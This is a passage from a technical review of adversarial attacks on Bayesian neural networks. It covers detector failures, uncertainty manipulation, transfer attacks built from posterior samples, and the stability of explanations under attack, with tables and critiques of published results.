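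Those two limits assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as the rejection rate rises to 50%. The actual curves bend, because each rejection also shrinks the set of remaining images. If a perfect detector has rejected a quarter of the test set, the rest consists of two clean images for every attacked one, so accuracy is 67% and not 75%. For a rejection rate $r$, the exact best and worst averages are

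$$\int_0^{1/2}\frac{1/2}{1-r}\,dr+\frac12\approx84.7\%,\qquad\int_0^{1/2}\frac{1/2-r}{1-r}\,dr\approx15.3\%.$$

The difference matters because several detectors scored very close to 15.3%, which makes them about as bad as a detector can be rather than a few points better.

### The claim that epistemic uncertainty detects attacks

Detecting attacks through uncertainty relies on the same assumption as the vanishing-gradient theorem, that adversarial images lie off the data manifold. If they do, sampled networks should disagree about them. Smith and Gal argued that mutual information should detect such images better than predictive entropy. An ambiguous digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high predictive entropy and would set off a false alarm, but its mutual information should be low if the networks agree that it is ambiguous.

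They tested the idea with Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST and on photographs of cats and dogs, and concluded that epistemic uncertainty could help detect attacks. But they also pointed out that mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, because expected entropy can't be negative. If an attack makes a two-class classifier give the wrong label an averaged probability of 0.99, the mutual information is at most 0.056 nats. An attacker who only wants a confident wrong label therefore limits both scores without trying to.

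Feng and colleagues examined the code for the cats-and-dogs experiment and found three faults.

The network used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. It uses the current batch's statistics during training, but should use fixed statistics at test time. The code left it in training mode and processed the clean, attacked and noisy images separately, so the detector could have told the groups apart by their batch statistics.

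The code also damaged the noisy control images by clipping their pixel values, which were on a scale of 0 to 255, to between 0 and 1. This erased most of the content and made the images look alike, so the network's uncertainty about them was very low. The detector accepted them and rejected both the clean and the attacked images, which made its performance curves look too good.

The last fault was the second softmax described earlier, which weakened the attack.

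After correcting the faults, Feng and colleagues found no sign that detection worked. Under the original ten-step PGD attack, with a budget of 10/255, accuracy stayed flat or fell as the rejection rate rose. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. A 40-step attack did more damage, but its gradients became small, so the researchers first attacked the network with dropout off, then took 40 more steps with dropout on to lower its uncertainty. Accuracy on the attacked images fell to 2%, and the detector failed.

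The failure may also be due to where dropout is applied. The printed code applies it only between the output of a ResNet-50 image network and the final two-class layer. All the posterior samples therefore receive the same features before dropout, so an attack that changes those features can mislead all the samples together. A posterior over every weight might produce more disagreement, so this result alone doesn't show that other Bayesian networks would fail in the same way.

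### PGD+ and the results by method

Feng and colleagues built a stronger attack, PGD+, to defeat a classifier and its detector together. It first takes 40 PGD steps that push the image away from the label the classifier originally predicted, then 40 steps that lower the predictive entropy while keeping the image within the original budget. The attacker doesn't need to know the true label.

The order matters. With two classes, if $\bar p$ is the averaged probability of the true label, the gradient of the predictive entropy is

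$$\nabla_xH=\ln\!\Big(\frac{1-\bar p}{\bar p}\Big)\nabla_x\bar p.$$

At $\bar p=0.9$ the logarithm is −2.2, so lowering the entropy raises the true label's probability and undoes the attack. At $\bar p=0.3$ it is +0.85, so lowering the entropy makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label. The attacker must therefore push the input across the decision boundary before starting to lower the entropy.

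The table gives the ASA on test sets with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The detector used predictive entropy. The network designs and numbers of posterior samples are the same as in the accuracy tests described earlier.

| Dataset | Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST | Mean-field variational inference | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
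| MNIST | Function-space variational inference | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mean-field variational inference | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Function-space variational inference | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
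| CIFAR-10 | Mean-field variational inference | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space variational inference | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

Some FGSM scores exceed 84.7% because FGSM left many attacked images correctly classified, and the images that became misclassified still tended to have higher uncertainty than clean images. Ordinary PGD was far more damaging, although it targeted only the label. For every method except HMC, it made the detector reject clean images before attacked ones. We would expect this from Smith and Gal's limit, since a strong attack on the label usually ends in a confident prediction.

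On MNIST, HMC did better than Feng and colleagues suggest when they say that all the methods failed and came close to the minimum score. Their summary is fair for the other three methods. Under PGD+, the HMC detector scored 60.16%, which is still better than random rejection, while function-space variational inference scored 17.52%. The HMC network was also less confident in its errors, with an average negative log-likelihood of 4.45 on the answers it gave, compared with 10.0 or more for the other methods. On Fashion-MNIST, however, HMC scored only 41.3%, which is worse than random.

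HMC's advantage may arise because its samples disagree more about off-manifold images, as the theory suggests. The attack may also have been weaker against HMC. Each attack step used ten networks, and a perturbation that makes those ten agree can still leave the hundred used for scoring in disagreement, particularly if the samples differ a lot. If the HMC network was trained on only 10,000 images, as the appendix states, the smaller dataset may also have left it more uncertain. Repeating the attack with more samples per step and with equal training sets would help separate these explanations.

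### Unfamiliar inputs that an attacker disguises

Detecting inputs from outside the training distribution is a more common use of Bayesian uncertainty than detecting attacks. Feng and colleagues tested this by mixing ordinary test images with an equal number from another dataset. The added images were clothing from Fashion-MNIST for the MNIST networks, digits for the Fashion-MNIST networks, and photographs of house numbers from SVHN for the CIFAR-10 networks. Every answer about an added image counts as wrong, so the detector should reject these images first.

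The attacker changed only the foreign images and tried only to lower their predictive entropy. The table gives the ASA before and after the attack.

| Dataset | Method | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 83.9% | 61.0% | 47.2% |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9% | 55.2% | 20.0% |
| MNIST | Mean-field variational inference | 83.9% | 48.2% | 18.0% |
| MNIST | Function-space variational inference | 84.1% | 60.0% | 15.5% |
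| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 77.6% | 61.9% | 45.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.1% | 40.5% | 21.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mean-field variational inference | 75.3% | 46.5% | 16.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Function-space variational inference | 76.8% | 28.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.5% | 75.3% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean-field variational inference | 79.2% | 73.0% | 15.3% |
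| CIFAR-10 | Function-space variational inference | 80.5% | 78.2% | 15.2% |

Without an attack, all the MNIST detectors were nearly perfect. Random noise of a similar size made little difference to any of the scores. PGD reversed the ranking for every method except HMC, so those detectors kept the foreign images and rejected the genuine ones. HMC again did best but did slightly worse than random rejection. On CIFAR-10, an evaluator who used only FGSM would have concluded that the detectors were robust.

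Arce and colleagues ran a similar test with smaller perturbations. They used variational inference to train a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each on MNIST digits. Their unfamiliar inputs were images of the letters A to J from the notMNIST dataset. They raised the predictive entropy of the digits and lowered that of the letters, using both attack objectives described earlier.

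They limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, this is much tighter than the MNIST limit of Feng and colleagues, which allows a length of up to $0.3\times\sqrt{784}=8.4$. Perturbations this small still removed nearly all the difference in entropy between digits and letters. When the system kept only the images with the lowest entropy, accuracy fell sharply at every threshold.

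Raising the entropy of the digits was easier than lowering that of the letters. The entropy split suggests why. Predictive entropy is high if the networks are unsure or disagree, but it is low only if nearly all of them are confident in the same label. An attacker may therefore find it easier to make a system reject legitimate inputs than accept foreign ones. However, the experiment used a very small network, and results on a larger one could differ.

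### Changing confidence without changing labels

An attacker can also make a system's rejections useless without changing any predicted label. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) proposed such an attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation without Harming Accuracy* and applied it to ordinary networks and to Monte Carlo dropout. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the attack raises the uncertainty of correctly classified images and lowers that of misclassified ones.

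Suppose a classifier labels eight out of ten images correctly and is least certain about its two errors. Rejecting the two most uncertain images leaves eight correct answers out of eight. After a successful attack, the classifier is most certain about its errors, so rejecting the two most uncertain images leaves six correct answers out of eight. Accuracy without rejection is 80% in both cases, so monitoring only the labels would not detect the attack.

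The attacker has to know which predictions are wrong before choosing the direction for each image. That may be hard in practice, which is why PGD+ uses the classifier's own prediction instead. But an attacker who only wants to overload human reviewers doesn't need the true labels, because raising the uncertainty of every image would be enough.

### Wine valuation and attacks on regression

For the winery experiment mentioned earlier, Arce and colleagues used a dataset of 4,898 white wines with 11 chemical measurements and a quality score for each. A rating agency receives the winery's false measurements and predicts quality with a Bayesian network that has three hidden neurons, which they sampled with NUTS, a form of HMC that sets its own trajectory lengths. The value of a bottle is

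$$g(x,y)=e^{y^2/100}-c(x),$$

where $y$ is the quality and $c(x)$ is the production cost.

With unaltered measurements, the expected value of the chosen wine was about 1.4. The attack reached its target of 3 with a perturbation of length 0.5. A one-step attack needed a larger perturbation and gave less stable results. In another test, the attacker tried to double the predicted mean quality and quadruple the variance. With a perturbation of length 0.7, the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 0.9. A company that checked the whole predictive distribution before buying would still have made the wrong decision.

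Uncertainty isn't always easy to change, as a simpler model shows. In Bayesian linear regression with known noise variance $\sigma^2$, the predictive variance at $x$ is

$$\sigma^2+x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x,$$

where $\Lambda^{-1}$ is the posterior covariance of the coefficients. The attacker controls $x$ but not $\sigma^2$. With plenty of well-spread data, the second term is tiny, and Arce and colleagues could hardly change the variance. With only ten training points, they could raise it by moving the input away from the data, although some inputs needed large changes.

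A large dataset doesn't always protect the model. When the two inputs had a correlation of about 0.98, the attack raised the variance even with 1,000 training points. If two inputs nearly always move together, the data contain few examples of them moving apart, so the model's uncertainty is high in that direction. The attack also shifted the predicted mean, even though its target kept the mean unchanged.

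### Attackers with partial knowledge

The attacks described so far assume full access to the model. Arce and colleagues repeated the wine experiment with four limits on the attacker's knowledge. The table gives the typical distance between the achieved value and the target of 3 for perturbations of length 0.5. If the starting value was 1.4, as in the main experiment, the initial distance was 1.6.

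| What the attacker had | Remaining distance from the target |
|---|---|
| The data but not the architecture | Close to zero |
| The seven most predictive measurements | 0.43 |
| A third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The seven least predictive measurements | 1.36 |

The attack with the least predictive measurements closed only a small part of the gap, though Arce and colleagues call it reasonably effective. Hiding the most informative measurements gave much more protection than hiding the architecture, which gave almost none. This suggests that a defender should first secure the inputs that influence the prediction most.

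The results were similar when the attacker tried to reshape the whole predictive distribution. Only the attacker with the seven least predictive measurements did much worse than the one with full access. At small budgets, the attacker with the seven most predictive measurements did slightly better than the one with full access, probably because of noise in the optimisation.

Partial knowledge was a greater obstacle in the synthetic linear regression, where the attacker had a different sample from the same population and assumed a different prior. At small budgets, attacks on the predicted mean worked nearly as well as with full knowledge, but no attack raised the predictive variance at any budget. The variance was already hard to change in that setting, so this failure doesn't show that withholding information from attackers generally protects uncertainty estimates.

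### Does an attack raise or lower uncertainty?

The experiments show that attacks can raise or lower uncertainty depending on their objective and strength, although some researchers expect a rise because attacked inputs are unusual. A weak attack often leaves the input near the decision boundary, where uncertainty is high, while a stronger one pushes it into a region where the classifier is confident in the wrong label. An attacker who targets uncertainty directly can raise or lower it, as Arce and colleagues showed in 2025 for networks with posteriors over their weights.

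Recent work on larger models also found that attacks can lower uncertainty, though it measured a different kind of uncertainty. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each label. CIFAR-10 images attacked with a budget of only 1/255 often had lower uncertainty than the clean ones, and the same trend appeared on several other datasets.

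Their method doesn't sample any weights. It treats the outputs of one fixed network as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If $c_k$ is the similarity between the image and the description of label $k$, then

$$\alpha_k=e^{(c_k+1)/\tau'},\qquad \text{epistemic uncertainty}=\frac{K}{K+\sum_k\alpha_k},$$

with $\tau'=0.07$. A rise of 0.05 in the similarity to one label roughly doubles that label's $\alpha_k$. If an attack moves an image towards the description of a wrong label, the sum can therefore grow and the uncertainty can fall, even though the evidence for that label is false. Lu and colleagues respond by changing how the model is trained.

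This uncertainty score can't measure disagreement between plausible weight settings, because there is only one setting. The CLIP result therefore doesn't show whether a posterior over the model's weights would detect the same attacks. Christensen and colleagues come closer to that question by using deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, but they tested unfamiliar classes rather than attacked inputs.

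## Do attacks built from posterior samples work on other networks?

Adversarial images built on samples from an approximate posterior fool unseen networks much more often than images built on a single network. In one ImageNet test, posterior samples gave a 91% success rate, compared with 74% for two ordinary networks that took slightly more training. Whether the posterior itself causes the improvement is less clear, because training one network to reach a flat region of the loss also helps considerably. In these experiments the attacker uses the Bayesian network and the target is usually an ordinary network, unlike in the partial-knowledge attacks of Arce and colleagues.

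### Why an attacker would sample the weights

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies a strict form of transfer attack, in which the attacker builds adversarial images on a substitute network without querying the target. The success rate is the share of these images that the target mislabels.

An attack on a single substitute can overfit to that network's particular weights. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, proposed sampling the weights instead. Suppose the attacker knows the target's architecture, training data and weight decay, but not its weights. Training starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, so two runs end at different weights. The attacker can therefore treat the target's weights as a random draw. If the posterior approximates the distribution of that draw, the attacker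 should look for

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal D}\big[p(y\mid x+\delta,\theta)\big].$$

This expectation is the posterior predictive probability of the true label. An attack on a Bayesian classifier minimises the same quantity, but here it is the probability an unseen target network assigns to the true label, averaged over possible targets.

The perturbation that minimises that average may not fool the most targets. In a two-class problem, a perturbation that lowers the true label's probability to 0.45 on every target fools all of them. One that lowers it to 0.05 on 70% of targets and leaves it at 0.95 on the rest has a lower average, 0.32, but fools only 70%.

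The argument also depends on ordinary training ending at weights distributed roughly like the posterior. Gubri and colleagues cite evidence that how often training finds a function correlates strongly with that function's posterior probability, and they list this assumption among the threats to their study's validity. They acknowledge that, under their assumptions, a deep ensemble samples from exactly the right distribution and would be the best substitute if computation were unlimited. Sommer and Rügamer object that ensembles weight solutions by how often training reaches them. That weighting helps this attack because the target comes from the same training process. The practical reason to use posterior sampling is therefore that it takes less computation than training many networks.

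### Success rates and training cost

Gubri and colleagues sampled weights with cyclical SGLD, a stochastic-gradient sampler that alternates between large steps to explore and small steps to sample. Five cycles of 45 epochs on ImageNet gave 15 sets of ResNet-50 weights, and six cycles of 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 gave 30 sets.

The main attack was I-FGSM, which is PGD without the random start. Each of its 50 steps uses the gradient from one posterior sample, and the next step uses another, so the attack takes no more computation than an attack on a single network. Using one sample per step also avoids the choice between averaging the samples' losses and taking the loss of their average prediction, because the two are the same for a single network.

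The table gives success rates against an ordinary network with the same architecture as the substitute. The maximum-norm budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and 0.1 on MNIST. Training epochs are in brackets.

| Substitute | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclical SGLD | 90.8% (225) | 92.7% (300) | 41.5% (50) |
| 1 ordinary network | 57.8% (130) | 77.6% (300) | 34.5% (50) |
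| 2 ordinary networks | 74.3% (260) | 84.8% (600) | 36.4% (100) |
| 5 ordinary networks | 92.8% (650) | 94.8% (1,500) | 43.1% (250) |
| 15 ordinary networks | 98.3% (1,950) | 97.8% (4,500) | 45.2% (750) |

With similar training computation, sampling raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points on ImageNet, 15 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on MNIST. Large ensembles did better still, as the argument implies. Matching the sampler on ImageNet would take 4.3 ordinary networks, estimated by interpolation, and 2.5 times as much training computation. Across the attacks tested on ImageNet, the computation ratio ranged from 2.5 to 3.5.

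The abstract reports a larger reduction in compute, from 11.6 to 2.4 exaflops for a success rate of 94%, but the 11.6 appears to be a mistake. In the results, the equivalent ensemble has 4.9 networks, and 11.6 exaflops is roughly 4.9 times the compute of the whole sampling run. Each ordinary network trained for only 130 epochs, compared with 225 for the sampling run, so the ensemble should need about 6.7 exaflops.

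Some of the largest gains that Gubri and colleagues report reflect a weak baseline. They counted a gradient as vanished if its Euclidean length was below $10^{-8}$. On CIFAR-10, 59% of the ordinary networks' gradients vanished, compared with only 3% of the sampled networks' gradients. This weakened attacks with a Euclidean budget most. In those attacks, an ensemble of 15 ordinary networks reached a success rate of only 62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92% for the sampler. On ImageNet, almost no gradients vanished for either substitute, so those results better measure what sampling adds.

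The same measurements are also relevant to the dispute about vanishing gradients in Bayesian networks. Gubri and colleagues trained an HMC network on MNIST with the code and settings of Carbone and colleagues. About 85.6% of the gradients vanished in the individual samples, and averaging didn't change that share. Cancellation across the posterior therefore can't explain most of the vanishing in that network. With variational inference on the same architecture, the share rose from 61% before averaging to 82% after, so averaging may have contributed there.

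### Targets with an unknown architecture

A Bayesian attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would also average over several architectures, weighting each by how well it explains the training data. Gubri and colleagues weighted them equally for simplicity. They held out one of five architectures as the target and built the attack on the other four.

On ImageNet, sampling weights for each of the four architectures raised the attack success rate by 12 to 30 points over using one ordinary network per architecture, with the same number of training epochs. Against EfficientNet-B0, the rate rose from 50% to 79%. On CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm, the gains were at most 10 points, and there was no gain against VGG-19. Using four ordinary networks per architecture, which took four times the training, gave a higher success rate than sampling against every CIFAR-10 target under that norm.

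The original argument doesn't explain why attacks succeed on a held-out architecture, because a posterior over ResNet weights assigns no probability to any EfficientNet. Gubri and colleagues infer that damaging directions are partly aligned across architectures. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain which property of the substitute helps an attack find these directions.

### Making the substitute "more Bayesian"

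A later method needs only a trained network and a short period of fine-tuning. In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) center a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction on the trained weights $\hat\theta$ and draw new weights from it during the attack. They also fine-tune $\hat\theta$ so that nearby weights fit the training data, and optionally use SWAG to estimate a separate variance for each weight.

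They tested each addition on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 substitute and a budget of 4/255. The table gives success rates averaged over six other architectures.

| Substitute | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Gaussian around the same weights | 36.2% | 57.4% |
| Gaussian after fine-tuning | 47.0% | 79.0% |
| Gaussian after fine-tuning, with SWAG | 50.7% | 83.4% |

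On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 substitute and a budget of 8/255, the full method averaged 91.3% over ten other architectures, compared with 27.7% for an ordinary substitute. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) extends the method by randomising the input as well as the weights.

Li and colleagues also report higher success rates than cyclical SGLD. With a budget of 4/255, they reached 61% to 82% on four other architectures, compared with 31% to 65% for cyclical SGLD. They copied the cyclical SGLD figures from a 135-epoch run in the earlier paper. That paper's main ImageNet test used 225 epochs, so the comparison may overstate the difference.

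The Gaussian is at best a loose approximation to a posterior. Li and colleagues varied its width to see which value made attacks transfer best, so the width doesn't measure how much the data constrain the weights. Fine-tuning produced the largest gain in the I-FGSM column, and it closely resembles a method with no Bayesian motivation.

### Flat regions of the loss

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network so that small changes to its weights don't raise the loss much. At each step, it finds the change of length $\rho$ that raises the loss fastest, to a linear approximation, and updates the weights using the gradient at that worse point:

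$$\Delta\theta=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta+\Delta\theta).$$

Li and colleagues replace an average over a Gaussian with the worst case inside a high-probability region. This gives the same $\Delta\theta$, with a different name for $\rho$. They then estimate the gradient at $\theta+\Delta\theta$ from a much smaller step in the same direction, so their update is approximately SAM.

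*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) tested SAM on a single substitute network, without sampling. Across ten ImageNet targets, attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 17.8% of the time with a budget of 4/255. Training the ResNet-50 with SAM and an unusually large $\rho$ raised this to 48.8%, and an adaptive version of SAM raised it to 53.1%. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised the success rate from 56.1% to 85.5%. Both versions took twice as much computation as ordinary training. The large $\rho$ slightly reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean ImageNet images, so a better fit to the data can't explain the improvement.

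Flatness could help because the target's loss is probably similar to the substitute's but not perfectly aligned with it. Suppose the substitute's loss has two bell-shaped peaks along some direction in the input, one with height 6 and standard deviation 0.1 and the other with height 4 and standard deviation 0.4. Maximizing the substitute's loss alone leads to the taller peak. If the target has the same peaks shifted by 0.2, the image at the substitute's tall, narrow peak has a loss of $6e^{-2}\approx0.8$ on the target, while the image at its wide peak has a loss of $4e^{-1/8}\approx3.5$.

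Averaging over sampled networks also favours wide peaks. If the peaks shift between networks by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average loss is about 2.7 at the centre of the narrow peak and 3.6 at the centre of the wide one, so an attack that maximises the average loss moves to the wide peak. Posterior sampling and flatness can therefore produce the same improvement, which makes their effects hard to separate by measuring success rates.

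Some attacks search for wide peaks directly. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) does this on a single substitute and reports better transfer than earlier gradient attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared adversarial images from several methods on one network and found a correlation of −1 between transfer and the variation in loss around each image. The negative sign fits the explanation, but a perfect correlation probably means that it was computed from very few points.

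### Diversity among the sampled networks

Flatness is only part of the explanation. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) separated flatness from diversity by building several substitutes from one training run. The method, large geometric vicinity, starts from a trained ResNet-50, continues training at a high constant learning rate, and saves the weights four times per epoch. The last column is the mean of the paper's results for eight ImageNet targets.

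| Substitute | ResNet-50 target | Inception v3 target | Mean of eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.3% | 5.3% | 23.1% |
| Ordinary network with random noise in its weights | 60.6% | 6.6% | 31.4% |
| One network with the average LGV weights | 84.9% | 12.2% | 50.3% |
| Average LGV weights with random noise | 90.2% | 13.5% | 55.8% |
| All the LGV networks | 95.4% | 25.3% | 70.9% |

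Averaging the LGV weights produces a point-estimate network in a much flatter region of the loss, with a largest curvature of 30, compared with 558 for the ordinary network. Using this network instead of the ordinary one more than doubled the mean success rate. Using all the saved networks added another 21 points, while random noise around their average added only about 5, so the benefit depends partly on the directions in which the networks differ.

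Those directions are partly shared between training runs. Gubri and colleagues took the differences between saved networks in one run and added them to the average weights from another. The resulting substitute beat random noise by 8.6 points on average but was 7.5 points worse than a substitute built from the second run's own differences. A good posterior approximation should capture directions in which the weights can vary without spoiling the fit, so these results are compatible with the Bayesian account. But LGV does not estimate a posterior, and its learning rate determines how widely the weights spread.

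Attacks seem to transfer better from one well-prepared architecture than from several different ones. In tests by Li and colleagues, attacks built from an ensemble of four ordinary networks with different architectures had an average success rate of 46.6% on seven ImageNet targets, while their own method averaged 92.2% using only ResNet-50.

The benefits of flatness and sampling also overlap. In Gubri and colleagues' experiments with SAM, LGV reached 53.5% starting from an ordinary network and 54.7% starting from a SAM network. The best single flat network reached 53.1%, nearly matching LGV's whole collection. Starting from a SAM network may help so little because LGV finds flat regions anyway, or because its high learning rate undoes SAM's effect.

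Ensembles not designed to sample a posterior can also match the Bayesian methods. Snapshot ensembles use a cyclical learning rate, as cyclical SGLD does, but save one network per cycle and add no noise. On ImageNet, Gubri and colleagues ranked them alongside cyclical SGLD and deep ensembles, ahead of methods that explore only one region of weight space. On CIFAR-10, fast geometric ensembling, which collects networks along a path of low loss, outperformed cyclical SGLD when trained for long enough.

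*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives little support to the idea that attacks built on a Bayesian substitute might also transfer well because the substitute is harder to attack. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robust accuracy and tested one from each tenth of the ranking as a substitute. Correlations between a substitute's robustness and how well attacks built on it transferred ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack, although ten networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

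The posterior argument is strongest when the attacker knows the architecture and training data. In that setting, adding more independently trained networks kept improving the attack, as the argument predicts. For unknown architectures, the experiments favour combining flatness and diversity, and a posterior approximation is one of several ways to get both. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) combines them explicitly and bounds how well an attack on a sample of substitutes carries over to the distribution they came from.

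### Tests on newer architectures

Most targets in the original experiments were convolutional networks. Li and colleagues used their ResNet-50 substitute to attack four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The attacks succeeded on between 22% and 44% of images, compared with between 4% and 6% for an ordinary substitute. Against a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, their method succeeded on only 11% of images, barely above the ordinary substitute's 9%.

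Recent comparisons show the same weakness. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) ranks the method of Li and colleagues best overall among attacks that use several substitutes, but finds that this group's results vary more on transformers than on convolutional networks. In *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), the same method was a baseline with four gradient attacks. Its average success over 12 targets was between 19% and 32%, and on the three transformers it ranged from about 5% to 22%. Three of the other targets had defences, so these averages aren't directly comparable with the 91% that Li and colleagues reported.

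The choice of substitute can also distort comparisons between methods. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that changing the substitute could by itself produce high success rates under a common test protocol. Comparisons between a Bayesian method and other methods should therefore use the same base architecture and training data for all of them. Otherwise, the Bayesian method's apparent advantage may come from the starting network.

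## What does averaging change in audits of explanations, privacy and fairness?

Auditors examine classifiers to learn which parts of an input produced a prediction, whether the outputs reveal training records, and whether similar people get similar results. With a Bayesian classifier, they can examine the averaged prediction or the separate posterior samples, and the results can differ. Experiments suggest that averaging makes explanations more stable and predictions for similar people more alike, but most of these experiments use attacks on the average loss, which can miss damaging inputs. There is less evidence on privacy, but in one small comparison, Bayesian networks revealed more about their training records than ordinary networks did.

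### Averaging an explanation

A saliency map gives each pixel a score for its contribution to one prediction. The simplest kind is the input gradient of the predicted class's score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. Under the epsilon rule, a unit $j$ with activation $a_j$ receives

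$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{\kappa+\sum_i a_iw_{ik}}\,R_k,$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $k$, and $\kappa$ is a small constant that stabilises the division. If a unit has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contribute 2 and 1, they receive relevances of 2 and 1 when $\kappa=0$. With $\kappa=0.1$ they receive 1.94 and 0.97, so a little relevance is lost.

A Bayesian network produces a different explanation map for each posterior sample. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) treat these maps as a distribution and use their mean as the basic explanation. They prove that the mean map equals the explanation of the mean output if the explanation method is linear in the network's function and doesn't otherwise depend on the weights. Gradients and integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from a neutral image to the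 input) meet these conditions, as does the simplest form of LRP in networks with rectified linear units. With these methods, an engineer can explain the mean output by computing the maps one at a time instead of holding every sampled network in memory.

However, the mean map explains whichever output the engineer averages. LRP often starts from the logits, and the mean map then explains the average logit, not the posterior predictive probability. The three sampled networks in the earlier example gave class 1 probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10. Suppose the first network's logit has a slope of 4 with respect to pixel A, the second's has a slope of 2 with respect to pixel B, and the third network uses neither pixel. The average logit has slopes of 1.33 for A and 0.67 for B, so A looks more important. But the averaged probability has slopes of only 0.06 for A and 0.16 for B, because a confident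 network's probability changes little when its logit changes.

A mean map can also hide disagreement between samples. A pixel with a relevance of 0.5 in eight samples and −1 in two has a mean of 0.2, the same as a pixel with a relevance of 0.2 in all ten. A map of the 10th percentile shows −1 for the first pixel and 0.2 for the second. Bykov and colleagues propose such quantile maps, along with an intersection map of the features that the samples share and a union map that also includes features only some samples use. A pathologist could then distinguish regions that nearly every sampled network highlights as evidence of cancer from regions that need a closer look.

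Bykov and colleagues also clustered the maps for a picture of trousers, using samples from a small convolutional network with dropout. The algorithm found seven groups with visibly different average maps. They interpret each group as a prediction strategy and its share of the samples as the strategy's strength. Clustering can also divide a continuous spread into groups, so this is weak evidence for seven separate strategies. However, it shows how much detail a single mean map can lose.

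### Explanations under attack

An attack can change an explanation while leaving the label alone. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2022), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether averaging prevents this. They measured the overlap between the most relevant pixels before and after an attack:

$$\frac{|\mathrm{Top}_k(R(x))\cap\mathrm{Top}_k(R(\tilde x))|}{|\mathrm{Top}_k(R(x))|},$$

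where $\mathrm{Top}_k$ is the set of the $k$% of pixels with the largest absolute relevance. Two unrelated maps would overlap by $k$% on average, so that is the right baseline for comparison, not zero.

The FGSM and PGD attacks changed pixels by up to 0.2 in 500 test images from each dataset. The Bayesian networks used HMC or variational inference, with 10, 50 or 100 posterior samples, and each ordinary network had the same architecture as its Bayesian counterpart. In one MNIST example with $k=30$, FGSM changed neither network's label. The overlap was 0.46 for the ordinary network and 0.68 for the Bayesian one, compared with 0.30 by chance.

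Across the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, explanations from Bayesian networks were generally more stable than those from ordinary networks and from networks trained on adversarial examples. This held for three LRP rules and for explanations of the networks' internal layers. On CIFAR-10, with a 20-layer network and variational inference, the improvement was modest. Carbone and colleagues suggest that this more complex dataset doesn't meet the conditions of their theory.

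The paper is unclear about what it averages. It describes the Bayesian explanation as the mean of the sampled networks' maps, but its formula averages their overlap scores. Averaging the maps first can raise the overlap by cancelling noise specific to each network, while averaging the scores only measures how stable a typical sampled network is.

The theoretical argument extends the vanishing-gradient theorem from the loss to the prediction. If the off-manifold gradients cancel, the averaged map contains only gradients along the manifold, which show the changes that matter. This could explain why a Bayesian map of a clean image is less noisy. It doesn't prove that the map is stable under attack, because an attacked image usually lies off the manifold, where the theorem doesn't apply.

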